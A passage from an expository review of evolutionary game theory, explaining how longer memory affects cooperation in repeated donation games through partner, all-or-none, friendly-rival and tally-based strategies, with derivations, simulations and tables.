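With one round of memory, a player must retaliate against a defection with a probability of at least 50%. With four rounds, 12.5% is enough, but it applies in each of the next four rounds. A defection saves the opponent c and stays in memory for n rounds. In each of those rounds, a player who retaliates at the minimum rate is c/(nb) less likely to cooperate, which lowers the opponent's payoff by c/n on average. After n rounds, these losses add up to c, exactly canceling what the opponent saved by defecting.

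The same reasoning proves the rule. Suppose the opponent defects in a share d of all rounds. Since each defection stays in memory for n rounds, the average share of defections in the player's memory is also d. A player who stays within the limits then cooperates at most 1 − d(c/b) of the time. On average, the opponent receives at most b − dc per round and loses (1 − d)c by cooperating, for a net payoff of at most b − c. This is true however the opponent chooses when to defect, so the rule holds against opponents with any length of memory. Conversely, if the player exceeds the limit for some k, the opponent can profit by repeating an n-round pattern with k defections, since the player will then always remember exactly k.

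A player who remembers four rounds and defects only if the opponent defected in two or more of them is too forgiving to keep cooperation stable. With b = 2 and c = 1, the limit on the probability of cooperating after one defection is 0.875, but this player always cooperates. An opponent who defects every fourth round therefore earns an average of 1.25 per round, compared with 1 from mutual cooperation.

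A counting strategy has only n + 1 probabilities instead of 2ⁿ, but it doesn't save any memory. To update the count, the player must know whether the move about to drop out of memory was a defection, so they must remember the whole sequence.

### Why longer memory makes stable defection rare

Longer memory also changes how common partners are among possible strategies. Glynatsi and colleagues compared partners with defecting equilibria, in which two copies always defect and neither gains by cooperating. If what a cooperator gives up is small enough relative to the benefit, partners fill more of the strategy space than defecting equilibria do, and their advantage grows with n for both reactive-n and counting strategies. Stewart and Plotkin had made a similar comparison for memory-n strategies.

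The conditions determine the size of this effect. A defecting equilibrium must not reward cooperation too much, so if the opponent cooperates in a share e of rounds, the player's average cooperation can be at most e(c/b). The table gives the volumes for b/c = 2. It shows partners as a percentage of the strategies that always cooperate after n cooperative moves, and defecting equilibria as a percentage of those that always defect after n defections.

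| Rounds remembered | Partners, reactive-n | Defecting equilibria, reactive-n | Ratio | Partners, counting | Defecting equilibria, counting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 44% | 6.3% | 7 | 38% | 13% | 3 |
| 3 | 36% | 0.1% | about 370 | 28% | 2.8% | 10 |

Partners become somewhat rarer as memory grows, but defecting equilibria almost disappear. When players remember four rounds (n = 4) and the benefit of cooperation is twice its cost (b/c = 2), a counting partner can cooperate with a probability of up to 0.875 after one defection in those four rounds. A counting strategy that sustains defection can cooperate with a probability of at most 0.125 after one act of cooperation in those rounds.

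This matters if people find new strategies by chance. A random draw practically never gives a probability of exactly 1, so in their simulations Glynatsi and colleagues also count a strategy as a partner if it cooperates at least 95% of the time after full cooperation and meets the other conditions. At b/c = 2, about 2.5% of random reactive-1 strategies qualify, compared with 2.2% of reactive-2 and 1.8% of reactive-3 strategies. With the same 5% tolerance, 2.5% of reactive-1, 0.3% of reactive-2 and 0.005% of reactive-3 strategies are defecting equilibria. A population with longer memories is therefore no more likely to find a partner strategy by chance, but it is much less likely to find one that makes defection stable.

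Volume explains only part of how common a strategy becomes, since the strategy must also survive once it has appeared. The simulations by Lesigang and colleagues with a half-cooperative action show both effects. At one benefit level, new strategies invaded fully cooperative and half-cooperative equilibria about equally often, but full cooperation was much more common because random draws produced fully cooperative equilibria more easily. Equilibria that leave the other player indifferent between all actions have as many free parameters as either of these families, but new strategies invaded them more often than any other kind, and they remained rare.

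### What evolves in simulations

Glynatsi and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players, all of whom initially always defected, with b = 1 and c = 0.5. Mutation was again rare, and at each step one player tried a new strategy whose cooperation probabilities were drawn at random between 0 and 1. The simulations ran for 10 million steps for n = 1 and n = 2, and for 20 million for n = 3.

The selection strength was β = 1, so payoffs considerably affected which strategies took over. A newcomer that earned the same as everyone else would have a 1% chance of taking over, while one that always earned 0.1 more (a fifth of the payoff from full cooperation) would have a 9.5% chance.

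In each of twenty runs, Glynatsi and colleagues recorded which strategy had resisted the most newcomers. The recorded strategies behaved like partners. They nearly always kept cooperating with a cooperative opponent, and they cooperated less often after defections, within the limits derived above.

Further simulations varied the cost of cooperation, the strength of selection and the length of memory. Cooperation was high only where partners were common. It could also have been high without partners, since a population of unconditional cooperators would cooperate fully, but such populations evidently don't last long enough to affect the result.

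Longer memory raised cooperation among reactive-n players. In *New publication*, a short summary of the work, Glynatsi (2025) adds that evolution favoured partners more as memory grew. Among counting strategies, the gain was much smaller. Longer memory also helped when players could react to both sides' moves, but again it helped less if they only counted. One reason may be the relative volume of partner strategies. At n = 3 and b/c = 2, partners have about 370 times the volume of defecting equilibria among reactive strategies, but only 10 times among counting strategies. Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that memory helps most when players use the exact sequence of moves. This is a little surprising in a donation game, where payoffs depend only on how often each side cooperates.

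The benefit of remembering more rounds also depends on the size of the population and how often players try new strategies. The simulations used 100 players and allowed only one new strategy at a time. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* reports that memory-1 players often fail to cooperate in donation games in populations of 100, but reach full cooperation in populations of 1,000 where players try a random strategy 1% of the time. A second remembered round would add little to cooperation in those larger populations.

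The same work finds that cooperation usually collapses because players drift towards leniency. The partner conditions can't prevent this, because two players who never defect first each earn b − c when they play each other, whether or not they would punish a defection. Selection therefore doesn't favour a partner over a more forgiving strategy, and chance alone can make the population so lenient that it no longer meets the conditions and defectors profit. In a large population, new strategies that appear often maintain a mixture that slows the drift.

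### Does it matter when the punishment comes?

The equilibrium conditions allow a reactive-2 player to punish a defection in the next round, in the round after that, or partly in each. However, the strategies that evolved in the simulations tended to have p(CD) below p(DC), meaning that players were more likely to defect if the opponent had defected in the last round than if it had defected two rounds ago.

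Glynatsi and colleagues attribute this to the way new strategies arise. The equilibrium conditions describe perfect partners, with p(CC) exactly 1, and among these the timing of punishment makes no difference. But random draws produce only near-partners, with p(CC) at, for example, 0.99. Two near-partners occasionally defect against each other without provocation. The near-partners that punished without delay resisted newcomers better. Counting strategies can't time their punishment this way because they must treat a recent defection and an old one alike.

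Prompt punishment would have a more direct advantage in a game that may end. The analysis assumes endless play, so a punishment two or four rounds later lowers the defector's payoff as much as an immediate one, and the results don't test how memory interacts with the continuation probability δ. As a simple illustration, suppose players begin by cooperating, respond as soon as there is a move to respond to, and treat missing rounds as cooperation. Against delayed tit-for-tat, a player who cooperates gives up c now and gains b two rounds later if the game lasts that long, so cooperating is worthwhile only if δ²b ≥ c. If punishment is spread evenly over n rounds, so that each remembered defection lowers the probability of cooperating by 1/n, the condition is b(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)/n ≥ c.

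| Strategy | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation at b/c = 2 | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Even punishment over two rounds | 0.62 | 2.6 |
| Delayed tit-for-tat | 0.71 | 3.4 |
| Even punishment over four rounds | 0.74 | 3.9 |

All four strategies are partners in the endless game. A player with a long memory can still use tit-for-tat, so the memory itself doesn't raise the required δ. That threshold rises when a player uses the memory to spread out or postpone the punishment, which also allows a partner to respond so mildly to a single defection.

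## What does longer memory add once players make mistakes?

Players who remember several rounds can punish a defection at length and still return to cooperation. This becomes valuable once players make mistakes, because tit-for-tat and grim, the one-round strategies that punish most effectively, can't recover from them. But a long punishment deters defection only if the game is likely to last long enough for players to carry it out.

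### What one mistake does

Suppose two players have been cooperating and player 2 defects by accident. What happens next depends on the strategy they share. Player 1's move comes first.

| Both players use | Mistake | 1 round later | 2 rounds later | 3 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | CD | DC | CD | DC |
| Grim | CD | DD | DD | DD |
| Win-stay lose-shift | CD | DD | CC | CC |

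The tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until someone makes another mistake, which is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation. In the long run they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes, so they cooperate in half their moves. This is true at every error rate above zero. Rarer mistakes only make each pattern last longer.

After one of two grim players defects by mistake, both keep defecting until they cooperate by mistake in the same round. At an error rate of ε = 0.01, they cooperate in only 1.5% of their moves, while two win-stay lose-shift players cooperate in 97%. Murase and colleagues give these rates for all sixteen deterministic memory-1 rules as mistakes become very rare. Only three rules still cooperate fully with a copy of themselves: always cooperate, win-stay lose-shift, and a rule that defects only after mutual defection. Of these,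 only win-stay lose-shift can be a Nash equilibrium, and only when b/c is at least 2.

### Why L jumps from 5 to infinity

Sun and colleagues found that in the endless game, L for deterministic reactive-1 strategies is 5 without errors and infinite at any positive error rate. The difference comes from tit-for-tat. L equals (V + K)/(V − K), where V is the variance of self-cooperation rates and K is their covariance with net giving. Without errors, V is 3/16 and K is 2/16. The two versions of tit-for-tat together contribute 1/16 to V, because the one that opens with cooperation always cooperates with a copy and the one that opens with defection never does. Once mistakes are possible, both versions cooperate with a copy half of the time, which is the average for the set, so they no longer contribute to V and it falls to 2/16.

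K stays at 2/16 because tit-for-tat already gave exactly as much as it received. V and K are now equal, so L is infinite. Both numbers shrink at higher error rates but remain equal. Only the unconditional strategies still cooperate with copies of themselves at an unusual rate, and they treat everyone alike. Repetition therefore no longer affects the threshold, which returns to its one-shot value. On a large ring, the threshold rises from 1.57 to 2, and in a well-mixed population no benefit is large enough.

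The jump is abrupt because an endless game contains infinitely many mistakes, however rare they are. In a game that may end, small error rates have small effects. Adding errors to the equations for the eight reactive-1 strategies gives the following values of L.

| δ | Expected rounds | L without errors | L with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
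| 0.99 | 100 | 5.0 | 37 |
| 1 | endless | 5 | infinite |

At this error rate, a pair makes its first mistake after about 50 rounds on average. Most games with ten expected rounds end before then, so tit-for-tat works almost as well as it would without mistakes. Among the games in the table, those with five expected rounds favour cooperation most, and much longer ones favour it far less.

### Memory-1 and longer memories

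Deterministic memory-1 strategies cope better with rare mistakes, but they still do worse than in the error-free game. The rates that Murase and colleagues list give a V of 7/64, or 0.109, compared with 0.188 without errors. K, calculated from the pairings in the limit of rare mistakes, is about 0.067, close to the error-free 0.071. L is therefore about 4.1 instead of 2.2. Fewer strategies cooperate reliably with their own copies, and those that do can still be exploited.

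Sun and colleagues found that L for this set turns negative as mistakes become more frequent. When L is negative, K exceeds V, so strategies that cooperate with their copies lose more to other strategies than they gain from each other, whatever the benefit. Repetition then makes cooperation harder than in a one-shot game. For instance, on a large network where everyone has four neighbours, the one-shot threshold is 4, but the threshold with repetition would be 6.5 if L were −10.

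At that point, reactive-1 strategies overtake memory-1 strategies in the endless game. Repetition neither helps nor harms reactive-1 players at any positive error rate. One likely reason for the reversal is that memory-1 players also respond to their own mistakes, whereas reactive-1 players ignore theirs.

For stochastic strategies, L rises steadily with the error rate instead of jumping, in both the reactive-1 and memory-1 sets. Reactive-1 strategies again take the lead when mistakes are frequent. The gradual rise makes sense because nearly all stochastic strategies already depart from any fixed pattern by chance, and an error rate of ε only moves each cooperation probability towards one half.

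Sun and colleagues report the same patterns for longer memories in their supplementary results: errors weaken the effect of repetition on cooperation, and reactive-n strategies are more robust to errors than memory-n strategies. They also write that strategies with longer memories can sustain cooperation despite errors by detecting patterns and enforcing reciprocity. L doesn't show this well because it averages over a whole set of strategies. Very few of the 65,536 deterministic memory-2 strategies handle mistakes well, and under weak selection those few are hardly more common than the rest.

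### All-or-none strategies

Hilbe and colleagues approached the problem from the other end. They listed three properties that a robust cooperative strategy should have and worked out which strategies have all of them:

- Players who have been cooperating with each other continue to do so.
- After any history, players who share the strategy return to mutual cooperation after at most k other rounds.
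- A player who cooperates while the other defects responds by defecting in each of the next k rounds.

These requirements almost completely determine how the players respond to a mistake. If player 2 defects by mistake, player 1 must defect for the next k rounds, and both must cooperate in the round after that. If player 2 cooperated during those k rounds, player 2 would be cooperating against a defector and would have to start a new punishment of k rounds, which would delay the recovery too long. So player 2 must also defect in all k rounds.

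This is the all-or-none strategy, AoN_k. A player cooperates only if both players made the same move in each of the last k rounds. Mutual defection counts as making the same move, so the players return to cooperation after k rounds of it. With k = 2, a mistake produces the sequence CC, CD, DD, DD, CC. With k = 1, the strategy is win-stay lose-shift. Hilbe and colleagues proved that any strategy with all three properties behaves like AoN_k in every situation that arises regularly when errors are rare. The result also covers larger groups, where players cooperate if, in each of the last k rounds, either everyone cooperated or nobody did.

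Since both players see the same record and apply the same test, they always intend the same move. Their moves differ only when exactly one of them makes a mistake, which happens with probability 2ε(1−ε) in every round, whether they intend to cooperate or defect. They therefore intend to cooperate in a share (1 − 2ε(1−ε))^k of rounds. At ε = 0.01, the resulting cooperation rate is 97.1% for k = 1, 95.2% for k = 2 and 89.7% for k = 5. Longer punishment lowers the rate because the players also punish each other after mistakes.

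Mistakes also protect all-or-none players from the drift towards leniency that can undermine partner strategies. If an AoN_k player accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator, the two moves differ, so the AoN_k player keeps defecting until further mistakes produce k matching rounds in a row. For k = 1, one more mistake is enough, and the all-or-none player exploits the cooperator about half of the time. For k = 2, it takes mistakes in two successive rounds, and at ε = 0.01 the exploitation lasts for almost the entire game. Unconditional cooperators therefore do badly in an all-or-none population and can't spread and make it easier for defectors to invade.

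### How long must the punishment last?

Consider two AoN_k players who are cooperating in a game with continuation probability δ, and assume that mistakes are very rare. If one of them defects deliberately, this player saves c. Both then defect for k rounds, and in each of these rounds the deviator loses the b − c that mutual cooperation would have brought. Defection doesn't pay if

c ≤ (b − c)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ)

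The players are also willing to carry out the punishment, because a player who cooperates while the other defects loses c and restarts the count of k rounds. The condition is therefore enough for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided the players treat the time before the first round as a run of matching moves and so begin by cooperating.

An AoN_k player needs to know only how many rounds have passed since the two players' moves last differed, counting up to k, and can update this count after each round. By the theorem of Levínský and colleagues, some best reply uses only the same count, so an opponent gains nothing from a more complicated plan. LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues (2026) proved in *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity* that, in games with δ below 1, any strategy played against AoN_k can be replaced by one that uses only this count without changing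 either player's payoff. This extends the Press–Dyson theorem, which assumed an endless game.

At δ = 1 the sum in the condition is k, so the condition becomes k ≥ c/(b−c), or

b/c ≥ (k+1)/k

Hilbe and colleagues derived the same condition for the endless game. It can be checked quickly using a player who always defects. The AoN_k player cooperates with this defector once every k + 1 rounds, so the defector earns b/(k+1) per round, which is no more than b − c exactly when the condition holds. If the benefit is only 1.2 times the cost, players need to remember five rounds.

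The table shows the lowest b/c at which AoN_k is an equilibrium for different game lengths. The last column gives the bound 1/δ, below which no strategy can sustain cooperation.

| δ | Expected rounds | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.00 | 2.33 | 2.14 | 2.03 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2.25 | 1.69 | 1.51 | 1.37 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.11 | 1.58 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
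| 0.99 | 100 | 2.01 | 1.51 | 1.34 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 1 | endless | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

Longer memory needs lasting interactions for a second reason, besides the time it takes to fill a memory. The k-th round of punishment adds only δᵏ(b−c) to the deterrent, because the game may end before then. At δ = 0.5, a player who considers defecting has a 6% chance of reaching the fourth round of punishment, so going from three rounds of memory to ten lowers the required b/c only from 2.14 to 2.00. In an endless game, the same change lowers it from 1.33 to 1.10.

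We can also fix the benefit and find how long the game must last. At b/c = 1.5, the sum of the powers of δ must be at least 2. One round of punishment is never enough, and two rounds are enough only if the game is endless. With k = 3, δ must be at least about 0.81, which corresponds to 5.3 expected rounds. With k = 5, it must be at least about 0.71, or 3.4 expected rounds. As k grows, the required δ falls toward 2/3, the c/b bound for this game.

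Longer memory lets players cooperate in somewhat shorter games than win-stay lose-shift would allow. Grim and tit-for-tat reach the c/b bound with one round of memory, but cooperation breaks down under both after a mistake. AoN_k restores cooperation after a mistake, and it comes closer to the bound the more rounds its players remember.

### Which memory-2 strategies are stable?

The three properties might rule out other good strategies, for instance those that punish after a delay. Hilbe and colleagues therefore tested every deterministic memory-2 strategy in the endless game with an error rate of 1%, checking whether any other such strategy could earn at least as much against it. For benefit-to-cost ratios between 1 and 10, they found eleven strict equilibria that cooperate with their own copies:

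| Type | Number | Cooperation rate with a copy | Lowest b/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| AoN₂ and equivalents | 4 | about 95% | 1.53 |
| AoN₁ and equivalents | 4 | about 97% | 2.04 |
| AoN₁ with delayed punishment | 3 | 95–97% | 2.02–2.08 |

The equivalent strategies differ only in how they respond to records that hardly ever arise. The thresholds are slightly higher than 1.5 and 2 because mistakes are not vanishingly rare. The table also shows that a longer punishment works at lower benefits but loses more cooperation after a mistake.

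Fifteen other equilibria lead to mutual defection, including always defect and grim. In eight more, two players using the same strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In another class, two such players defect for a long time, start cooperating after a particular sequence of mistakes, and continue until other mistakes end the cooperation.

### What evolves when players make mistakes

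Hilbe and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players to see which equilibria it would reach. The players started as permanent defectors and occasionally tried a random stochastic strategy. The researchers set c to 1, the error rate to 0.1% and the selection strength to 1, and tested ten million new strategies in each run.

With two rounds of memory, cooperation rose sharply once b/c passed 1.5, where AoN₂ becomes stable. With one round, it rose more gradually and became substantial only above 2, where win-stay lose-shift becomes stable. A second round of memory therefore helps most when cooperation is only moderately profitable, since players can cooperate fully with one round if b/c is high enough. These differences are far larger than in the weak-selection model because payoffs here strongly affect which strategies survive.

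Hilbe and colleagues also recorded the most common strategy in each of ten runs at b = 3. Players were almost certain to cooperate if both had cooperated in every round they remembered, and more likely to cooperate when their moves had matched. Memory-2 players could have used win-stay lose-shift, but they mostly used strategies closer to AoN₂. Their strategies resembled the ideal less closely than memory-1 players' strategies did. Hilbe and colleagues suggest this is because each of the sixteen two-round records arises less often, so selection has fewer chances to correct a poor response to it.

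In another set of simulations, players remembered how often each side had cooperated in the last two or three rounds, but not when. They tended to cooperate if both sides had been equally cooperative, but remembering more rounds no longer raised cooperation much. An all-or-none player needs to know whether the two players' moves matched in each round, and counts don't show this. For example, each player cooperated once whether the last two rounds were CD and DC, where the moves never matched, or CC and DD, where they always did.

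One round of memory is enough if a strategy only has to withstand defectors. Hilbe and colleagues point out that a generous tit-for-tat player who forgives with probability 1/(k+1) retaliates for k rounds on average, and therefore resists permanent defectors at the same benefit-to-cost ratio as AoN_k. But this player doesn't exploit unconditional cooperators, so they can spread, and defectors can then invade.

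### Strategies that never lose to an opponent

All-or-none players can still earn less than an opponent. Against a permanent defector, they try to cooperate once every k + 1 rounds, and each time they lose c and get nothing back. Murase and Baek looked for strategies, which they call friendly rivals, that recover from mistakes and also never earn less than their opponent in the long run, whatever strategy the opponent uses. These two aims conflict because a player should forgive an accidental defection and punish a deliberate one without knowing which it was.

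Among the 65,536 deterministic memory-2 strategies, 7,639 recover full cooperation with a copy of themselves as errors become rare, and 2,144 never lose to an opponent. Only eight, called friendly rivals, do both, whereas we would expect about 250 if the two properties were unrelated. No deterministic memory-1 strategy does both. With three rounds of memory there are 7,018,265,885,034 friendly rivals, but they make up only one in 2.6 million deterministic strategies, compared with one in 8,192 for memory-2. A player with a longer memory therefore has many more friendly rivals available, but is much less likely to find one by picking at random.

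The third round also makes a faster recovery possible. Suppose Bob defects by mistake while Alice cooperates. In the quickest recovery, Alice punishes Bob by defecting once while he cooperates, and then both cooperate again.

If Alice remembered only two rounds, Bob could exploit this arrangement. He defects, accepts her single punishment, and then defects again when she returns to cooperation. Alice now remembers that she defected and that Bob defected in the following round. This looks the same as if she had defected by mistake and Bob had punished her, so she cooperates. Bob has defected twice and been punished once, and he can do it again. If Alice remembered a third round, she would see that Bob defected first.

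Murase and Baek single out one memory-3 strategy, CAPRI, because people can state it in words. A player using CAPRI cooperates after mutual cooperation, accepts punishment for their own mistake, punishes the other player's defection once, recovers cooperation when either player cooperates after mutual defection, and otherwise defects. When the researchers occasionally introduced CAPRI into evolving populations of memory-1 players, it did very well across a wide range of benefits, population sizes and error rates. Unlike all-or-none strategies, CAPRI does not need a minimum ratio of benefit to cost in an endless game. This would change in a shorter game, because players need time to restore cooperation.

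Larger groups need more memory. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* describes a similar strategy for n players that requires remembering the last 2n − 1 rounds, which is three for a pair and seven for a group of four. The strategy can also repair rare mistakes of perception, in which a player misreads what someone else did. These mistakes are harder to repair because the players no longer agree on what happened. The players fall into defection, which eventually gives them all the same record again, and further mistakes then lead them back to cooperation.

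### Keeping a running tally

A player can keep a single number that reflects the whole game instead of memorising each round. Two recent strategies do this in different ways.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity*, proposed a rule called CURE. A player using it subtracts their own number of defections from the other player's, and cooperates as long as the difference is no greater than a tolerance Δ. With Δ = 0, CURE plays the same as tit-for-tat when there are no errors. With a higher tolerance, two players can each defect by accident occasionally without the other retaliating, and they forgive a defection more easily if both have defected about equally often so far.

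In an endless game, CURE ensures that both players earn the same on average, whatever the opponent does and however often mistakes occur. Without mistakes, this makes CURE an equilibrium. If an opponent earned more than b − c, the CURE player would too, but the two together can't earn more than 2(b − c). With mistakes, CURE is only approximately an equilibrium, because an unconditional cooperator does slightly better against CURE than CURE does against itself.

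The equilibrium result also depends on the game being endless. If Δ is 1 or more, an opponent can defect Δ times at the start and then cooperate forever without provoking any response. These defections don't affect an average over endless rounds, but they raise the opponent's payoff in any game with δ below 1.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, describe a rule called CORE that keeps a tally of agreement instead. The tally starts at zero and rises by one whenever the two players make the same move. Once it reaches a threshold, the player cooperates, and the tally stays there as long as the moves match. A mismatch lowers the tally by one if it is below the threshold and resets it to zero if it is at the threshold. CORE is an equilibrium in the endless game if the threshold is at least c/(b−c), the same condition as for AoN_k.

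The table compares how often two copies of each strategy cooperate in an endless game. The highest possible rate is 1 − ε.

| Strategy | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CURE, tolerance 1 | 98.7% | 87.2% |
| Win-stay lose-shift (AoN₁) | 97.1% | 75.6% |
| AoN₂ | 95.2% | 63.8% |
| CORE, threshold 5 | 89.9% | 44.4% |
| AoN₅ | 89.7% | 39.7% |
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 50% |

When one move in ten goes wrong, a strategy that requires five rounds of agreement in a row does worse than tit-for-tat. CURE does much better because the two players' mistakes tend to cancel out.

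In a mixed population, a strategy must do more than cooperate well with copies of itself. Li and colleagues added CURE to 14,641 memory-1 strategies, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and it became predominant. When they raised the reward for mutual cooperation far enough, win-stay lose-shift predominated instead, so CURE's tally was most useful where cooperation was harder to sustain. But Zhang and colleagues found that unconditional cooperators can invade CURE because it doesn't exploit them. CORE exploits them and can then take over.

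They also added CORE to the complete sets of deterministic memory-1 and memory-2 strategies, and cooperation rose considerably when the threshold was eight or more. They attribute this to a b/c of 1.2, at which no memory-1 or memory-2 strategy can sustain cooperation in equilibrium, although the caption to these results gives b = 2. But when CORE players with thresholds from 1 to 50 competed, moderate thresholds won, because low ones don't deter other strategies and high ones waste too many rounds after a mistake.

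Another weakness of CORE is that its tally starts at zero, so two players with a threshold of five defect against each other for the first five rounds. The effect is negligible in an endless game, but in games that end, even players who make no mistakes cooperate in only 59% of expected rounds at δ = 0.9 and 3% at δ = 0.5. Starting the tally at the threshold would avoid this.

The tally's one clear advantage over a fixed memory is that players with different thresholds can still cooperate. Zhang and colleagues found that all-or-none players with different values of k generally can't. Suppose an AoN₁ player meets an AoN₂ player and one of them makes a mistake. Both defect in the next round. The AoN₁ player has now seen one matching round and cooperates, but the AoN₂ player still remembers the mistake and defects. Their moves differ again, which restarts both punishments. This cycle repeats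 every two rounds until another mistake makes their moves match in a round where they would otherwise differ. If their memories differ by more than one round, they need several such mistakes in a row.

Suppose two CORE players have thresholds of three and five, and both their tallies have fallen to zero. After three rounds of mutual defection, the first player cooperates alone and its tally drops back to zero, while the second player's tally falls only from three to two. Three more rounds of mutual defection bring both players to their thresholds, and they cooperate. CORE players can therefore differ in how much agreement they require, whereas an all-or-none player benefits from a longer memory only among others who remember equally far back.

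## Do other models of evolution agree, and do they need long memory?

In most other evolutionary models, longer memory also makes it easier for cooperation to evolve. The main exceptions are two recent sets of simulations in which players who remember one round cooperate almost fully, as long as they often try new strategies.

In an early numerical study, *Effects of increasing the number of players and memory size*, Hauert and Schuster (1997) simulated an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with stochastic strategies and gave the players longer memories. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak counts this among nine studies suggesting that longer memory helps cooperation evolve, then shows how much players can achieve without longer memory.

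### How many strategies resist invasion?

Stewart and Plotkin (2015), in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, studied an endless public goods game with n players. A contribution costs the contributor C and adds B to a pool that all n players share equally. With two players, this is a donation game with b = B/2 and c = C − B/2, because contributors get back half of the B they add.

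The players remember only how often they cooperated in the last m rounds and how often the others did. With two players, a strategy therefore has (m+1)² responses, or 121 for ten rounds, compared with more than a million for a full memory-10 strategy.

Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if selection does not favour any single newcomer in a population that uses it. In a very large population, the robust strategies are the Nash equilibria. In a small one, a newcomer can also spread by lowering the residents' average payoff, because when N players meet in pairs, each resident plays one game against the newcomer and only N − 2 against other residents.

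The effect appears in reactive-1 strategies at b = 1.5 and c = 1. In a very large population, a generous tit-for-tat player can forgive up to 33% of defections and still resist every newcomer. In a population of ten, the limit is 28%. Defecting strategies can reward cooperation up to 67% of the time in the very large population, and up to 72% in the population of ten, before a cooperative newcomer outperforms them. This agrees with Stewart and Plotkin's general finding that larger populations have more robust cooperative strategies and fewer robust defecting ones.

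Their main measure is volume. The volume of robust cooperation is the probability that a strategy is robust when it is drawn at random from those that continue to cooperate after full cooperation. They define the volume of robust defection in the same way. They derived conditions for robustness and checked them by testing a million random strategies against 100,000 random newcomers.

These volumes matter because chance can replace even a robust strategy with one that is easier to invade, as in the drift towards leniency described earlier. The population therefore keeps switching between cooperation and defection, and the relative volumes determine how long it spends in each.

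As memory grows, both volumes shrink, but the volume of robust defection shrinks faster. Stewart and Plotkin attribute this to a difference in how effectively players can punish. A rare defector among cooperators has a lot to lose if the others stop cooperating, but defectors can do little to discourage a rare cooperator, who gets almost nothing anyway. Longer memory makes punishing the defector more effective without adding much to the punishment of the cooperator. Glynatsi and colleagues later found the same imbalance between partners and defecting equilibria.

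Larger groups make cooperation harder. The net loss from contributing is C − B/n, so with C = 1 and B = 1.2 it rises from 0.4 in a pair to 0.88 in a group of ten. If the whole population plays as one group, withholding contributions no longer works as punishment, because it reduces everyone's share by the same amount and the defector doesn't fall behind anyone.

### When memory itself can evolve

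Sun and colleagues give everyone in a population the same memory length, while Stewart and Plotkin let memory length change. They started with ten players who remembered one round, waited until the mix of strategies had settled, and then allowed occasional mutations that added or removed one round of memory. The payoffs were C = 1 and B = 1.2, which for a pair means b/c = 1.5.

When the players met in pairs, defecting strategies were most common at first. Memory then lengthened, cooperative strategies took over, and the average payoff rose five- to tenfold. When all ten played in one group, memory grew to only two rounds over 50,000 generations, and defection remained more common than cooperation.

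A robust strategy resists every newcomer, however much the newcomer remembers. Memory still lengthened because chance sometimes replaces a robust strategy with a weaker one that newcomers can displace. Stewart and Plotkin drew a million random resident strategies at each memory length from one to ten rounds. In pairwise games, newcomers that remembered one round more than the residents took over more often than newcomers that remembered one round less.

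They then deducted 0.1 from each player's payoff for every round remembered. Memory settled at an intermediate length, and cooperation increased less. Full cooperation earns a player only 0.2 per round, so the deduction for remembering two rounds would cancel the whole gain.

In the contests of Schmid and colleagues, by contrast, players with less memory could displace those with more. Both players kept searching for better strategies, which gave an advantage to the one with fewer numbers to adjust. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, the resident strategy doesn't change while a newcomer tries to invade, which may explain the different results.

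I would be cautious about assuming the effect is the same size in larger populations. Hilbe and colleagues also simulated a population of 100 players who only counted past cooperation, and extra rounds helped them little.

### Best replies to unknown opponents

Li and Kendall (2013), in *The Effect of Memory Size on the Evolutionary Stability of Strategies*, did not simulate mutation but rated each strategy by the probability that it is a best reply to an arbitrary opponent. This addresses the gap in the Press–Dyson theorem, which deals with only one opponent at a time.

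Li and Kendall start from the fact that a strategy with limited memory responds in a fixed way to each record it can remember. Someone can therefore design an opponent that cooperates forever after one response and defects forever after the other, so a player that gives the wrong response loses all later cooperation. They argue that, for any memory length, some strategy with a longer memory is more likely to be a best reply. They state this both for endless games and for games that may end.

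Both parts of the claim have problems. The proof assumes that the best reply to an opponent with L rounds of memory eventually repeats a cycle of at most L moves. This assumption fails for a memory-1 opponent who cooperates only after a round in which the opponent defected and the player cooperated. In an endless donation game, the player's best reply is to alternate, cooperating when the opponent defects and defecting when the opponent cooperates. This earns (b − c)/2 per round, more than any constant sequence of moves, and its cycle has two moves, while the proof allows only one.

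The claim also fails if games are short enough. At best, cooperating now secures the opponent's cooperation in every later round, which is worth δb/(1−δ). This is less than c when δ is below c/(b+c), or 0.25 with b = 3 and c = 1. Always defect is then a best reply to every opponent, and a strategy with longer memory can't do better.

Li and Kendall note that their theorems may not hold if players make mistakes. Their measure also leaves out how much a player loses when a strategy is not a best reply, and the size of that loss matters for evolution.

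To illustrate the theory, they designed a strategy called MEM2, which every two rounds chooses tit-for-tat, tit-for-two-tats or always defect. In a tournament of 19 strategies with δ = 0.98, or 50 expected rounds, it averaged 3.045 per round, ahead of grim at 2.799 and tit-for-tat at 2.668. Once MEM2 has chosen always defect twice, it keeps defecting for the rest of the game. This requires remembering choices from more than two rounds ago, so MEM2 is not a memory-2 strategy as defined here. Its success shows that a well-designed rule can use extra information in a fairly long game, but it doesn't show that a second round of memory was the reason.

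### Trying new strategies more often

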